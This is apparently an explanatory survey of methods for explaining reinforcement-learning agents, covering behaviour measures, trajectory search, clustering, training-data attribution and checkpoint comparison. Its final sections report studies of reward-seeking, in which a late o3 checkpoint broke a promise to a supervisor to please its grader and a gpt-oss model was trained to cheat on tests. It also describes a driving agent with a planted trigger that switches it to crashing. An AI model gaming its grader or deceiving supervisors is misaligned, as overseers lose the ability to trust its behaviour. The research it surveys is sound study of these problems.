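A person asking about yesterday's trip wants to know what would have happened that day, which an average over many trips doesn't show. If one storm had delayed both roads, the simulator could include the same storm in both futures, and the left road would have returned 3 instead of 1. If the delays were independent, a record of the usual road wouldn't show whether the left road was clear, so the answer would be a 50% chance of 7 and a 50% chance of 3.

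## Patterns of behaviour across many episodes

The delivery robot's turn at the fork is a single choice, so people can question it by naming one alternative. Some puzzling behaviour appears only across many choices. In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well, except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. The song may suit every one of those queries, so only its frequency needs explaining. A description of the whole policy wouldn't help much, because most of it would cover what the recommender does well.

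### Turning a behaviour into a number

Rachum and colleagues define a *behaviour measure* as any function that takes a policy and returns a number:

m : Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A larger m(π) means that the policy π shows the behaviour more strongly.

One definition of a behaviour requires it to have four properties, based on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of behaviour as a tendency to act in certain ways in certain situations. An example is a warehouse robot that drives too fast towards people.

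- *Action-based:* the behaviour consists of actions the agent tends to choose, such as speeding up.
- *Recurring:* it happens in more than one episode.
- *Graded:* a policy can show it strongly, weakly or to any degree in between.
- *Scoped:* only some situations, or some parts of the action, count. What the robot does when nobody is ahead is irrelevant.

For a self-driving car, they suggest this measure of tailgating:

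m(π) = average over the observations o in D of [1 − π(slower | o)]

D is a fixed set of observations in which the car ahead is close, and π(slower | o) is the probability that the policy slows down. Suppose D contains four observations, with gaps of 12, 10, 8 and 5 metres, and the policy slows down with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The measure is the average probability of not slowing down, (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.4. Most of this total comes from the two wider gaps, so the policy tends to brake late.

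Two different policies can have the same average. The music recommender would score 0.1 if it played the song with probability 0.1 after every query, or if it always played the song after a particular tenth of the queries and never after the rest. In the first case it makes sense to look for a cause in the song, and in the second, in the queries that trigger it.

### Action probabilities instead of crashes

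Researchers can calculate the 0.4 without running the car, which saves computing time and avoids random variation from the traffic. This also makes the measure differentiable, so they can calculate how a tiny change to any weight in the policy network would change m. They could then trace a behaviour back to whatever changed those weights in training.

The definition allows outcomes, because in a given environment, crash rate and expected return also assign a number to each policy. The advantages come from using a fixed set of observations.

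However, the measure may be a poor guide to what happens on the road. If a car never comes within 12 metres of another, training never corrects its action probabilities at that distance, so they could be arbitrary. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe two others. One policy may start to overtake from 20 metres behind and another from 10, so a measure based on the 20-metre observation would miss the second. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times, and a good measure has to combine them.

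Their own demonstration uses a highway simulator. From recorded runs, they picked six moments when the agent moved left, moved right or sped up and then crashed two steps later, with two moments for each action. Their collision measure is the average probability of those actions at those moments, so a crash caused by failing to brake would not affect it.

During training, the agent first learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra speed added more reward than the crashes took away. The researchers found this explanation by dividing the return into its parts and didn't need the collision measure.

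The paper proposes a way to state the problem and does not test any explanation method. It describes how three existing methods could use m in place of the return. One attributes behaviour to training data. Another, Beechey and colleagues' use of Shapley values, would divide m among the features of an observation. The simulator's observations contain 25 numbers, so an exact calculation would involve 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations.

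The third is COUNTERPOL, which would search for the smallest policy change that brings m to a target. But the smallest change that lowers the collision measure might alter the agent's behaviour at little more than the six chosen moments, so the agent would still crash elsewhere as before.

### Searching recordings for a described pattern

A user can also describe a pattern and watch examples of it with *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), a search tool for recorded trajectories. An expert first defines predicates, statements that are true or false in each frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The user then chooses a start, an end and a condition on what happens in between. The menus for a highway simulator allow 30,000 different queries.

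The program translates the query into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a clip matches "lane 1 until behind" if the car stays in lane 1 until it is behind another car. The program reads the recording forwards to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where it starts.

In the first study, 40 people without training in logic matched queries to clips and descriptions. They did better than chance on all six questions and answered four of them correctly about 90% of the time. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

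The second study used an agent with a planted fault. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then a second policy took over and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students guessed the trigger from two clips and then investigated, eight with the search tool and five with a HIGHLIGHTS summary. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with the search tool and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with the summary. After investigating, four of the eight students with the search tool named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five with the summary.

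The groups were small, and the scoring may explain part of the fall. Listing the right trigger among several guesses earned 2 points at first, but the final answer had to be a single guess. The trigger also combined two predicates from the search menus, which made it easy to look up.

A search shows only the clips that match the query. One student asked for clips ending in lane 1 to see whether the agent would fail to get there, and the experimenter had to explain that clips of failures would not appear. To learn how often the agent reaches lane 1, the student would also need the clips that begin the same way and end elsewhere.

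### Clusters and phases

Other researchers use an algorithm to divide recordings into groups and then try to work out what each group represents. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, did this for partly trained agents in three tasks: HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot; the submarine game Seaquest; and a small grid with lava and two goals. Their method has four steps:

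1. A network compresses each moment, along with what led up to it, into one of a fixed list of codes. It learns codes that help to predict the states that follow.
2. A graph links the codes, using how often one follows another and the distance between them.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the graph, and each cluster counts as a behaviour.
4. A separate network learns to imitate the actions in each cluster. To explain an action, the program assigns it to the cluster whose imitator comes closest.

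The method found ten clusters for HalfCheetah, ten for Seaquest and twelve for the grid. The researchers gave them labels such as "filling oxygen" and "crossing lava", but three of the Seaquest clusters were all "exploration variety", and one of the grid clusters was hard to identify. They had also adjusted the balance between the two quantities in step 2 to get clusters that people could interpret, so getting such clusters is weak evidence that the agents had these units of behaviour. The printed formula adds distance to link strength, which would favour grouping dissimilar codes, although the stated aim is to group similar ones.

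Rishav and colleagues describe the assignment of actions to clusters as highly accurate, but support this with examples rather than accuracy figures. Step 4 always picks a cluster, even if no imitator comes close to the action.

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, looked for the phases of a stride in one well-trained HalfCheetah policy. They recorded five runs of 1,000 steps, reduced each state from 17 numbers to a point on a plane, and clustered the points. They tried between 2 and 20 clusters and kept the number that made the next cluster easiest to predict. For cluster i, they measured unpredictability by the entropy

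Hᵢ = −Σ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ, summed over all clusters j

Here pᵢⱼ is the proportion of steps from cluster i that lead to cluster j. The ten clusters are called phases. Phase 7 led to phase 8 in 250 of 251 cases, so its entropy was about 0.03. Phase 5 led to phase 0 in 276 of 546 cases and to phase 6 in 244, so its entropy was higher, at about 0.87. From phase 5, the robot either began a new stride or went through four more phases, in which it landed on its rear leg and jumped again.

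For each phase, Yasui and colleagues fitted a simpler model that predicts the force at each joint by adding up contributions from the features of the state. These models explained between 61% and 90% of the variation. In phase 5, the body's tilting speed contributed more when the longer route followed. The researchers conclude that the policy switches routes based on tilting speed, but they did not alter that speed to see whether the next phase changed.

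The transition counts also suggest a simpler reading of the phases, as something close to numbered positions in a repeating movement. Only three of the 621 steps in phase 3 led to another step in the same phase, and most of the other phases were just as short. A robot that replayed a recorded sequence of movements, with no policy, could produce similar clusters.

### Graphs and rules

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use the agent's actions to form the groups. In their *abstract policy graph*, each node is a group of states and each link gives the probability of moving from one group to another. Their algorithm first groups states by the action the policy takes. It then splits a group if a yes-or-no feature makes enough difference to the state value:

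importance = (average value without the feature − average value with it) × √(p₀p₁)

Here p₀ is the share of states in the group that lack the feature, and p₁ is the share that have it. Splitting stops when the absolute value of every feature's importance is below a threshold.

The trained cleaning robot goes right from both the top left square, worth 8.1, and the top middle square, worth 9, so the two squares start in one group. The feature "in the middle column" has an importance of 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45, ignoring the sign. With a threshold of 0.5, the squares stay together, and the graph has a simple route of up, right and down.

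But one of the two moves from this group stays inside it and the other leaves, so the graph gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability of exactly two moves to the right is therefore only 0.25 in the graph, although the robot always makes two. A threshold of 0.4 would add a node and remove this error.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented production task in which making one item can require others. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. Given a tenth of the non-terminal states, the method was more than 93% accurate at identifying whether a feature mattered, and given 80% of them, it was 98.7% accurate. Its predictions of later actions were consistently right when the task involved no chance, but otherwise became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went.

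These tests used values from an exact planning algorithm, and a neural network's estimates would be less reliable. As *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes, the evaluation was computational, so it doesn't show whether people understand the graphs. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) use a related model to estimate what an agent intends at each moment.

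Recordings can also yield if-then rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese and colleagues describe each recorded situation with predicates that a user chooses. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the agent's actions. Under one such rule, a warehouse robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

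The researchers check the rules using the *activation rate*, which is how often the rules recommend a given action when the agent takes it. For two warehouse robots, the rate for the full set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30%, so the rules still missed most of the robots' actions. The rules for loading a shelf were the most reliable, including in larger warehouses. Movement was harder to capture, perhaps because a robot can turn right either directly or by making three left turns.

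The activation rate doesn't penalise rules that recommend an action too often, so "always move forward" would score 100% for that action. Readable rules can also be easy to misinterpret. Veronese and colleagues explain one loading rule as applying when the robot is one cell below a shelf, but the rule's printed conditions put shelves at distance zero.

Comparing agents' rules can reveal differences in behaviour that the return doesn't show. In one game, two agents defended a landmark against a third. The defenders shared a goal, but their rules differed nearly as much from each other as from the opponent's. The researchers suggest that each defender learned to cover a different landmark.

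### Units of the agent or of the observer

A cluster can help people describe an agent without matching anything the agent uses. One warning sign is a result that depends heavily on the analyst's settings. *Learning from the Test* (2026) reports how many behavioural patterns a testing program detected at three settings of a distance threshold:

| Threshold | CartPole | Hopper | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
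| 0.1 | 100 | 1,030 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 94 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 57 | 3 |

There is no good reason to say the Hopper agent has 57 behaviours rather than 1,030. The MountainCar count is much more stable, which suggests its groups are real features of the recordings. But they could come from the shape of the hill the car must climb rather than from the agent.

Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy acquired its phases internally, but they clustered the robot's postures and speeds and did not examine the network's activations, so the recordings alone can't confirm this. A stronger test would be to edit the activations, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. If the longer stride is a unit for the policy, an edit in phase 5 should be able to start the whole sequence, not just one unusual movement. The abstract policy graph is more likely to reflect the agent because its first groups come from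 the policy's actions, although its later splits depend on value estimates that the policy may never use.

By contrast, the driver with the planted fault did contain two policies and a switch between them, so researchers could test a discovery method by checking whether it finds that switch. None of the four discovery studies included such a test.

### When the measure assumes the answer

Choosing a measure by hand avoids having to interpret a cluster, but the formula may not capture the behaviour it is named after. The tailgating formula gives the highest possible score, 1, to a policy that always changes lanes when it gets close to another car, because the policy never slows down. An explanation method could still return an answer when asked why this policy tailgates, even though it doesn't.

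Rachum and colleagues also suggest measuring sycophancy in a language model by the probability that it replies "You're right to push back". Whether this reply is flattery depends on whether the user is right. If the sample includes users with valid objections, training that makes the model better at admitting mistakes would also raise its sycophancy score.

Groups found automatically can also be based on the outcome they are meant to explain. *Divergent Paths* (2026) turns the recorded steps of language-model agents into a graph for each task, to show where successful and failed attempts diverge. For a medical task, the researchers removed the last step of every recording because it contained the diagnosis that determined the grade. Otherwise, a cluster of wrong diagnoses would have predicted failure very well without explaining it.

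*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) groups written descriptions of what such agents did and uses a language model to name the groups. Stronger instructions to verify answers raised the share of verification that used a reference only slightly, from 19% to 22%. Giving the agents a checking tool changed their behaviour much more clearly, though part of that change was the use of the tool, which itself counted as verification.

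## How training produced the policy

A behaviour measure can show how strongly a car tailgates, but not how it learned to. To find out, researchers look for the past experience that led the agent to tailgate, or compare copies of the policy saved before and after the tailgating began.

### Deleting experience and training again

The easiest case is *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and takes no actions during training. Suppose the cleaning robot learns from 40 dry trips and 10 wet ones that an earlier robot made, with every Q-value starting at zero. It learns a value of 7.29 for going up and 5 for going right, so it goes up. If someone deletes the dry trips and trains a new robot, its estimate for going up stays at zero and it goes right. If someone deletes the wet trips instead, the new robot still goes up, so the decision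 depends on the dry trips.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, a separate paper from the one on COUNTERPOL, apply this idea to larger tasks. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes a decision. But even 60 trajectories have more than a billion billion subsets, and each would need a newly trained agent. So they remove whole groups of similar trajectories, in five steps:

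1. *Encode the trajectories.* A sequence model reads the observations, actions and rewards of a trajectory and outputs a list of numbers for each one. The average of these lists represents the trajectory.
2. *Cluster them.* An algorithm called X-means groups similar trajectories and chooses the number of groups itself.
3. *Summarise the data.* The program adds up the representations of all the trajectories, divides by a constant and rescales the result into positive numbers that sum to 1. It does this for the full data set and for each version with one cluster missing.
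4. *Retrain.* A new agent learns from each reduced data set, with the same algorithm, starting weights and settings as the original.
5. *Attribute.* In the state in question, the program finds the new agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several tie, it picks the one whose data summary is closest to that of the full data. The cluster missing from that agent's data is the explanation.

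Deshmukh and colleagues used 60 trajectories from a grid world, 717 from Seaquest and 1,000 from HalfCheetah. They cut the Seaquest trajectories into pieces of 30 steps and the HalfCheetah ones into pieces of 25. This gave 10 clusters for the grid world, 8 for Seaquest and 10 for HalfCheetah, with labels such as "falling into the lava" and "filling in oxygen", so the method required training 28 extra agents. To explain a decision, the method shows the three trajectories in the chosen cluster that best match the situation. Rishav and colleagues object that a long trajectory can contain several behaviours, so they attribute actions to shorter segments. Their objection applies mainly to the grid world, where Deshmukh and colleagues kept the trajectories whole.

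A more serious problem is that the fifth step always returns a cluster. Suppose the robot's dry trips form two clusters, one from the mornings and one from the evenings. Removing either leaves enough dry trips to learn from, and removing the wet trips also changes nothing, so all three new robots still go up. They tie with a difference of zero, and the program then picks the cluster whose removal changes the data least, which could well be the wet trips. The robot that picked up two keys posed the same problem.

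The tie-break also rarely matters when actions are continuous, like the forces on HalfCheetah's joints, because two agents hardly ever differ from the original by exactly the same amount. Without a tie, the program picks the largest change in the action and doesn't look for the smallest change in the data.

### What a second team could reproduce

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tested four of the original paper's claims:

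- An agent that learns from fewer trajectories predicts a lower return from the initial state.
- The trajectories in a cluster show similar behaviour.
- Trajectories far from the state in question can influence the decision there.
- People can correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision.

*Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, a second attempt at reproduction, also notes that the original researchers had released code only for the grid world. The grid-world results largely held, but results on HalfCheetah and Q*bert, an Atari game not in the original paper, contradicted the first claim. The evidence on the fourth claim, which included a study with 20 people, did not support it.

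The first claim does not always hold, because some experience is bad for an agent and removing it can help. Even if the claim had always held, it would have been weak evidence for the method, because agents usually do worse with less data, whichever trajectories are removed. A better test would compare removing the chosen cluster with removing a random set of trajectories of the same size, and check which changes the decision more often.

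In the original human study, Deshmukh and colleagues compared people's attributions of an agent's decisions with the trajectories the method had picked. The two differed 30% of the time. The study counted these differences as human errors and concluded that people need automatic attribution, but some may have been the method's errors.

*TREX* extends this approach to agents with several objectives, such as running fast and saving energy. A user sets the weight of each objective, and the method measures how removing a cluster of behaviour changes the balance between them. With two objectives, the score for cluster c is

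score(c) = |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and ΔR is the fraction of an objective's return that is lost when the cluster is removed. (The printed formula has ΔR₁ twice, evidently by mistake.) Suppose the weights are equal, and removing a cluster of long leaps lowers the return for speed by 20% and raises the return for saving energy by 10%. The score is |0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × (−0.1)| = 0.15. A cluster whose removal lowers both returns by 20% scores zero. This is intended, because such a drop may only mean that the remaining data are poor. But a uniform drop scores zero only if the weights are equal. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the same 20% drop scores 0.10.

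*TREX* also uses different data, recorded from the finished agent. It trains a smaller agent to reproduce the recorded behaviour, then trains further copies, each with one cluster of the data left out. The results therefore show which behaviours an imitator needs to be trained on, but not which experiences taught the original agent.

### When the agent collects its own data

Most of the agents in the earlier sections learned *online*, alternating between acting and learning, which makes deletion much harder to interpret. Suppose a new cleaning robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value and chooses at random when there is a tie. All its estimates start at zero, and it goes right on its first trip, which happens to be wet. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for going right falls to −2, so the robot goes up from then on.

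To measure the effect of that first trip fairly, someone would have to remove it, run the rest of training again with new trips, and repeat this many times because of the random choices. Deleting the trip and retraining a robot on the remaining records, all of them dry, isn't enough, because those records might never have existed without it. The robot would have started its second trip with both estimates at zero and might have gone right. When an agent learns from millions of steps, nobody can rerun training this way for each one.

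Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by analyzing one round of training at a time. They study proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. In each round, the agent collects a batch of records with its current policy, then makes a series of small updates using only that batch. Because the data are fixed within a round, the researchers can estimate how much each record contributed to that round's change in the policy.

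They start by choosing a target f, a quantity that depends on the policy's weights. For a question about a single action, the target is the logarithm of the probability that the policy takes it. A behaviour measure such as the one for tailgating could also serve. The influence of a record z is then

I(z) = Σ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, z), summed over the updates j that use z

Here θⱼ is the list of weights before update j. The gradient ∇f is the direction that raises the target fastest, and ∇L is the direction in which training on the record moves the weights. The result is positive if moving in that direction raises the target and negative if it lowers it.

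The cleaning robot that goes up with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 shows how this works. Suppose its policy on the starting square has just two adjustable scores, one for each action, which a softmax function turns into these probabilities. The direction that makes going up more likely is 0.2 for the first score and −0.2 for the second. At the start of a round, the two possible records have these effects:

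| Record | Advantage | Push on the two scores | Influence on going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went up | 0.46 | 0.09, −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Went right | −1.83 | −1.83 × (−0.8, 0.8) = 1.47, −1.47 | 0.59 |

One wet trip increases the robot's tendency to go up as much as sixteen dry trips do. Someone who looked only for past examples of the robot going up would miss the wet trip, its most influential experience.

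### A target for the return

People may also want to know which records helped the agent earn more reward. In supervised learning, they could measure each record's effect on a validation set, a fixed collection of examples held back from training. An agent has no such set, because the states it will meet depend on its policy. Returns also vary so much between episodes that estimates based on them are very noisy.

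Hu and colleagues therefore build a substitute from the policy at the start of the round:

f(θ) = average of [log π(a | s) × Â(s, a)] over that policy's records

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy with weights θ takes action a in state s, and Â is the estimated advantage. The target rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. The records are the same ones the agent is learning from, which saves computation.

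This is somewhat circular, since a record counts as harmful if it pushes against the general tendency of its own batch. Hu and colleagues reply that the batch as a whole is fairly reliable even when individual records are wrong. That is reasonable if the errors are scattered, but if the critic misjudged most of the batch in the same way, the few correct records could look harmful.

The most harmful records had wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, they included bad actions with high positive advantages and good actions with negative ones. The researchers estimated the true advantages by running many rollouts from the same states and actions, and found that many of the recorded advantages had the wrong sign and that the errors were large. The same problem could affect the cleaning robot. If its critic estimated the value of the starting square as 4 instead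 of 6.83, a wet trip with a return of 5 would seem to have an advantage of 1, and training would make going right more likely.

A critic that plays no part in choosing an agent's actions can still cause the agent to behave badly. Influence scores can also be used to improve training. Hu and colleagues removed records with negative scores from a single round, trained again from the same checkpoint and got better returns. Doing this in every round, with the share of records removed tuned for each task, reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20% to 67%. Removing records at random made the agents significantly worse than ordinary training, so the scores clearly contain information. But removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, probably because the effects of separate records don't add up.

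### How one driving habit formed

Hu and colleagues also followed a single behaviour through training. In a highway simulator, they tracked the records that did most to make a car slow down when it was close behind another. The behaviour formed in three phases:

1. At first, the most influential records were any in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one. The traffic situation hardly mattered.
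2. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, in which the car was also close behind another.
3. Near the end, almost all the influence scores were close to zero, and the records at the top of the list showed no clear pattern apart from the first one.

To measure the change from the first phase to the second, the researchers calculated how much the influence scores of similar records differ:

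roughness = Σ wᵢⱼ(Iᵢ − Iⱼ)² / Σ wᵢⱼ, summed over pairs of records i and j

The weight wᵢⱼ is larger for more similar situations. If two similar records have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the squared difference between the scores is 0.01; if the scores are 0.9 and −0.5, it is 1.96. Roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low in the third.

In the third phase, the car still slows down because of its past experience, but it learns almost nothing from the latest round. Applying the method only to the finished agent will therefore produce a ranking that is mostly noise.

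There may therefore be no single list of experiences that taught the car to slow down. The records that started the habit were about braking in general, and later records tied it to the right situations. A full account would need both. Adding up the scores from separate rounds doesn't provide that account, because the earlier rounds also determined what the later ones contained. Hu and colleagues accept that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a record's score doesn't show what the agent would have become without it.

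### Following a record into later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, take on that question. They define the effect of removing a record z as

effect = f(final policy trained without z) − f(final policy)

Everything after the removal counts, including the different data that the altered policy would collect. Running training again for every record would take far too long, so their method, RL-IF, estimates the effect from a single training run. It starts with the small shift in the weights that removing the record would cause, written Δ, and calculates how each later update would change that shift:

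Δⱼ = AⱼΔⱼ₋₁ + BⱼΔ₀

The first term is the effect through *parameter updates*, since slightly different weights lead to a slightly different update even on the same data. The second term is the effect through *later sampling*. Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the round, when the agent collects its data, and B estimates how much the resulting change in the data would alter the update. The second term is absent in the round where the record appears, because the data already exist. After the last update, multiplying Δ by the gradient of the target gives the estimated effect.

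A record can look harmful at first but prove helpful later. Suppose a record changes one weight by 1 and another by −2, and the target rises by 1 for each unit increase in either weight. The immediate effect is 1 − 2 = −1. If each of the next two rounds halves the second change and leaves the first unchanged, the effect becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues found such cases in Lunar Lander. Some records of actions that steadied the lander had a harmful effect over a short period but a beneficial one over several rounds. The opposite also happened. Local scores tended to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode. Explanations based on a single round can therefore be misleading, because the sign of a record's influence can depend on the number of rounds over which it is measured.

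To test their estimates, the researchers removed groups of records, retrained the agent with newly collected data, and compared the change in the target with the change the scores had predicted. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the scores ranked the groups perfectly and 0 means their ranking was unrelated to the correct order. The local method is TracIn, which Hu and colleagues adapted for their own scores.

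| Method | Ant (a four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Local method | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, parameter updates only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, parameter updates and later sampling | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF is better than the local method, but these correlations are modest. If the scores and effects follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.22 means that the method picks the more influential of two groups about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results also cover only two rounds of training, whereas a complete run can have hundreds.

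The last two rows are almost identical, so including later sampling added practically nothing, which is surprising because later sampling is what sets online learning apart. Liu and colleagues also prove that the contribution of later sampling grows only slowly with the number of rounds under certain assumptions, including smooth changes and a learning rate that shrinks over time. But a test over two rounds gives an altered policy only one chance to collect different data. The proof also wouldn't cover the robot whose first wet trip stopped it from ever going right again, because its choice flips all at once. Liu and colleagues leave open when sampling effects become dominant.

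Weak scores can still be useful for training. Filtering data with RL-IF over windows of up to five rounds reduced the number of rollouts needed to match ordinary training by 42.8% on average. In Ant, the highest average reward was 1,643 with RL-IF, 862 with Hu and colleagues' filter, and 734 with ordinary training. Filtering works even when the scores are right only slightly more often than wrong, because the benefits add up over thousands of records. Determining whether a particular episode taught the agent to brake requires much more reliable scores.

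### When AlphaZero learned about king safety

Researchers who cannot trace single records can still compare checkpoints. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) did this for the self-taught chess program. They used probes, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, but looked for concepts that people already had names for. These ranged from whether a player has a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop, to a conventional chess program's overall evaluation of the position.

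The researchers trained a probe for every concept at every layer of AlphaZero's network, and repeated this for many checkpoints. The resulting charts show what the network represents, in which layer, and at what point in training. Many concepts were easier to read from the network's activations than from its input, so the network must have computed something relevant to them. Many also appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run showed a very similar pattern.

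McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from human concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the number and strength of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important much later. A human beginner might describe their progress in the same way, but AlphaZero's choice of openings did not simply repeat the history of human play.

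The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, so the dates don't show why king safety came late. It may be hard to compute, and the network may first have had to build the simpler features it depends on. Or the early games may have been so poor that an exposed king rarely decided them, which left the network little to learn from. Training an early checkpoint on games played by a late one could help distinguish these explanations. If king safety then became important almost at once, the poor early games probably caused the delay.

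The cleaning robot's checkpoints have the same limitation. They show that its estimate for going up was first above zero on the fourth trip, although the three earlier trips were just as necessary.

### Mixing an old policy with a new one

Researchers can also compare checkpoints by experiment. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) combined two versions of a search agent, a language model that looks up information before it answers a question. Only one version had gone through reinforcement learning. The agent's work has four parts: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. Either version can handle each part, so Selvendran ran all 16 combinations and used Shapley values to divide the improvement among the parts.

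Suppose there were only two parts, and the agent got 20% of questions right with the old version of both, 25% with the new version of either one, and 50% with the new version of both. Each part would get a Shapley value of 15 percentage points, even though each adds only 5 points by itself and the other 20 points of the 30-point gain come only from combining them. Selvendran reports these interactions separately.

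Reinforcement learning improved the search agents' accuracy by up to 32 points, but better query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In smaller models without earlier instruction training, much of the gain came from reasoning and search decisions improving together. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formatted answers, more of it came from better answer extraction.

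Replacing one part and measuring the result gives causal evidence about what changed between the two versions, but not about which training questions or rewards caused the change.

### An early and a late version of o3

It is harder to tell when in training an agent acquired a trait that doesn't affect its score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model does what its developers want or what it believes its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. They call the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so watching how checkpoints behave would not show when reward-seeking arose.

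To separate the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers took two copies of the same checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers did not state these preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or realise that it was being tested. If the two copies then behave differently, the model is responding to what it believes about the grader.

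Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
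|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive than the early one to beliefs about the grader. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it less honest, since it broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. The opposite belief made it keep its promise almost every time. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps because they all discuss honesty.

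Højmark and colleagues used 14 coding evaluations in which documents described preferences about matters such as double quotes. Over training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, but the effect changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have shown up in both cases, so the results are some evidence that the late checkpoint had not just become better at absorbing them. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

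This experiment shows that beliefs about the grader *cause* the behaviour within a checkpoint, and that their effect grew between the early and late checkpoints. It doesn't identify why the effect grew. Over that period, the model practised on many tasks, became more capable and presumably learned more about how graders work, and any of these could be responsible.

### Why a trait spreads

The same researchers also compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests for reward. On average, the original shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and the trained version by 86. Because the difference in training is known, the comparison is good evidence that rewarding this kind of cheating can increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that the same thing happened to o3.

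Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread or die out.

A simple calculation shows how selection works. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, and the others earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.52. Attempts that mention the grader therefore have an average advantage of 0.08, and the rest have one of −0.02. As a result, training will tend to make mentions of the grader more common.

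Careful checking, rather than the mentions themselves, may have raised the reward, if the model mentions the grader mostly when it is also checking its work. Training would still reinforce both, since it adjusts the probability of everything the model wrote in a successful attempt. Rewards and mentions would therefore rise together under either explanation. To distinguish the two, one could edit the mentions out of some attempts, leave the checking in, and see whether the reward falls.

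The framework from Apollo Research predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 training attempts in a single environment. A trick that works only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are instead split equally across 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced at most 10 times. Working out what the grader rewards could help in every environment, so that strategy could still be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

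*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, leads to a similar prediction. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. When the initial probability of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic axes, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking ends up dominating from those where it doesn't. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability therefore requires the variety of training to increase by a roughly fixed factor.

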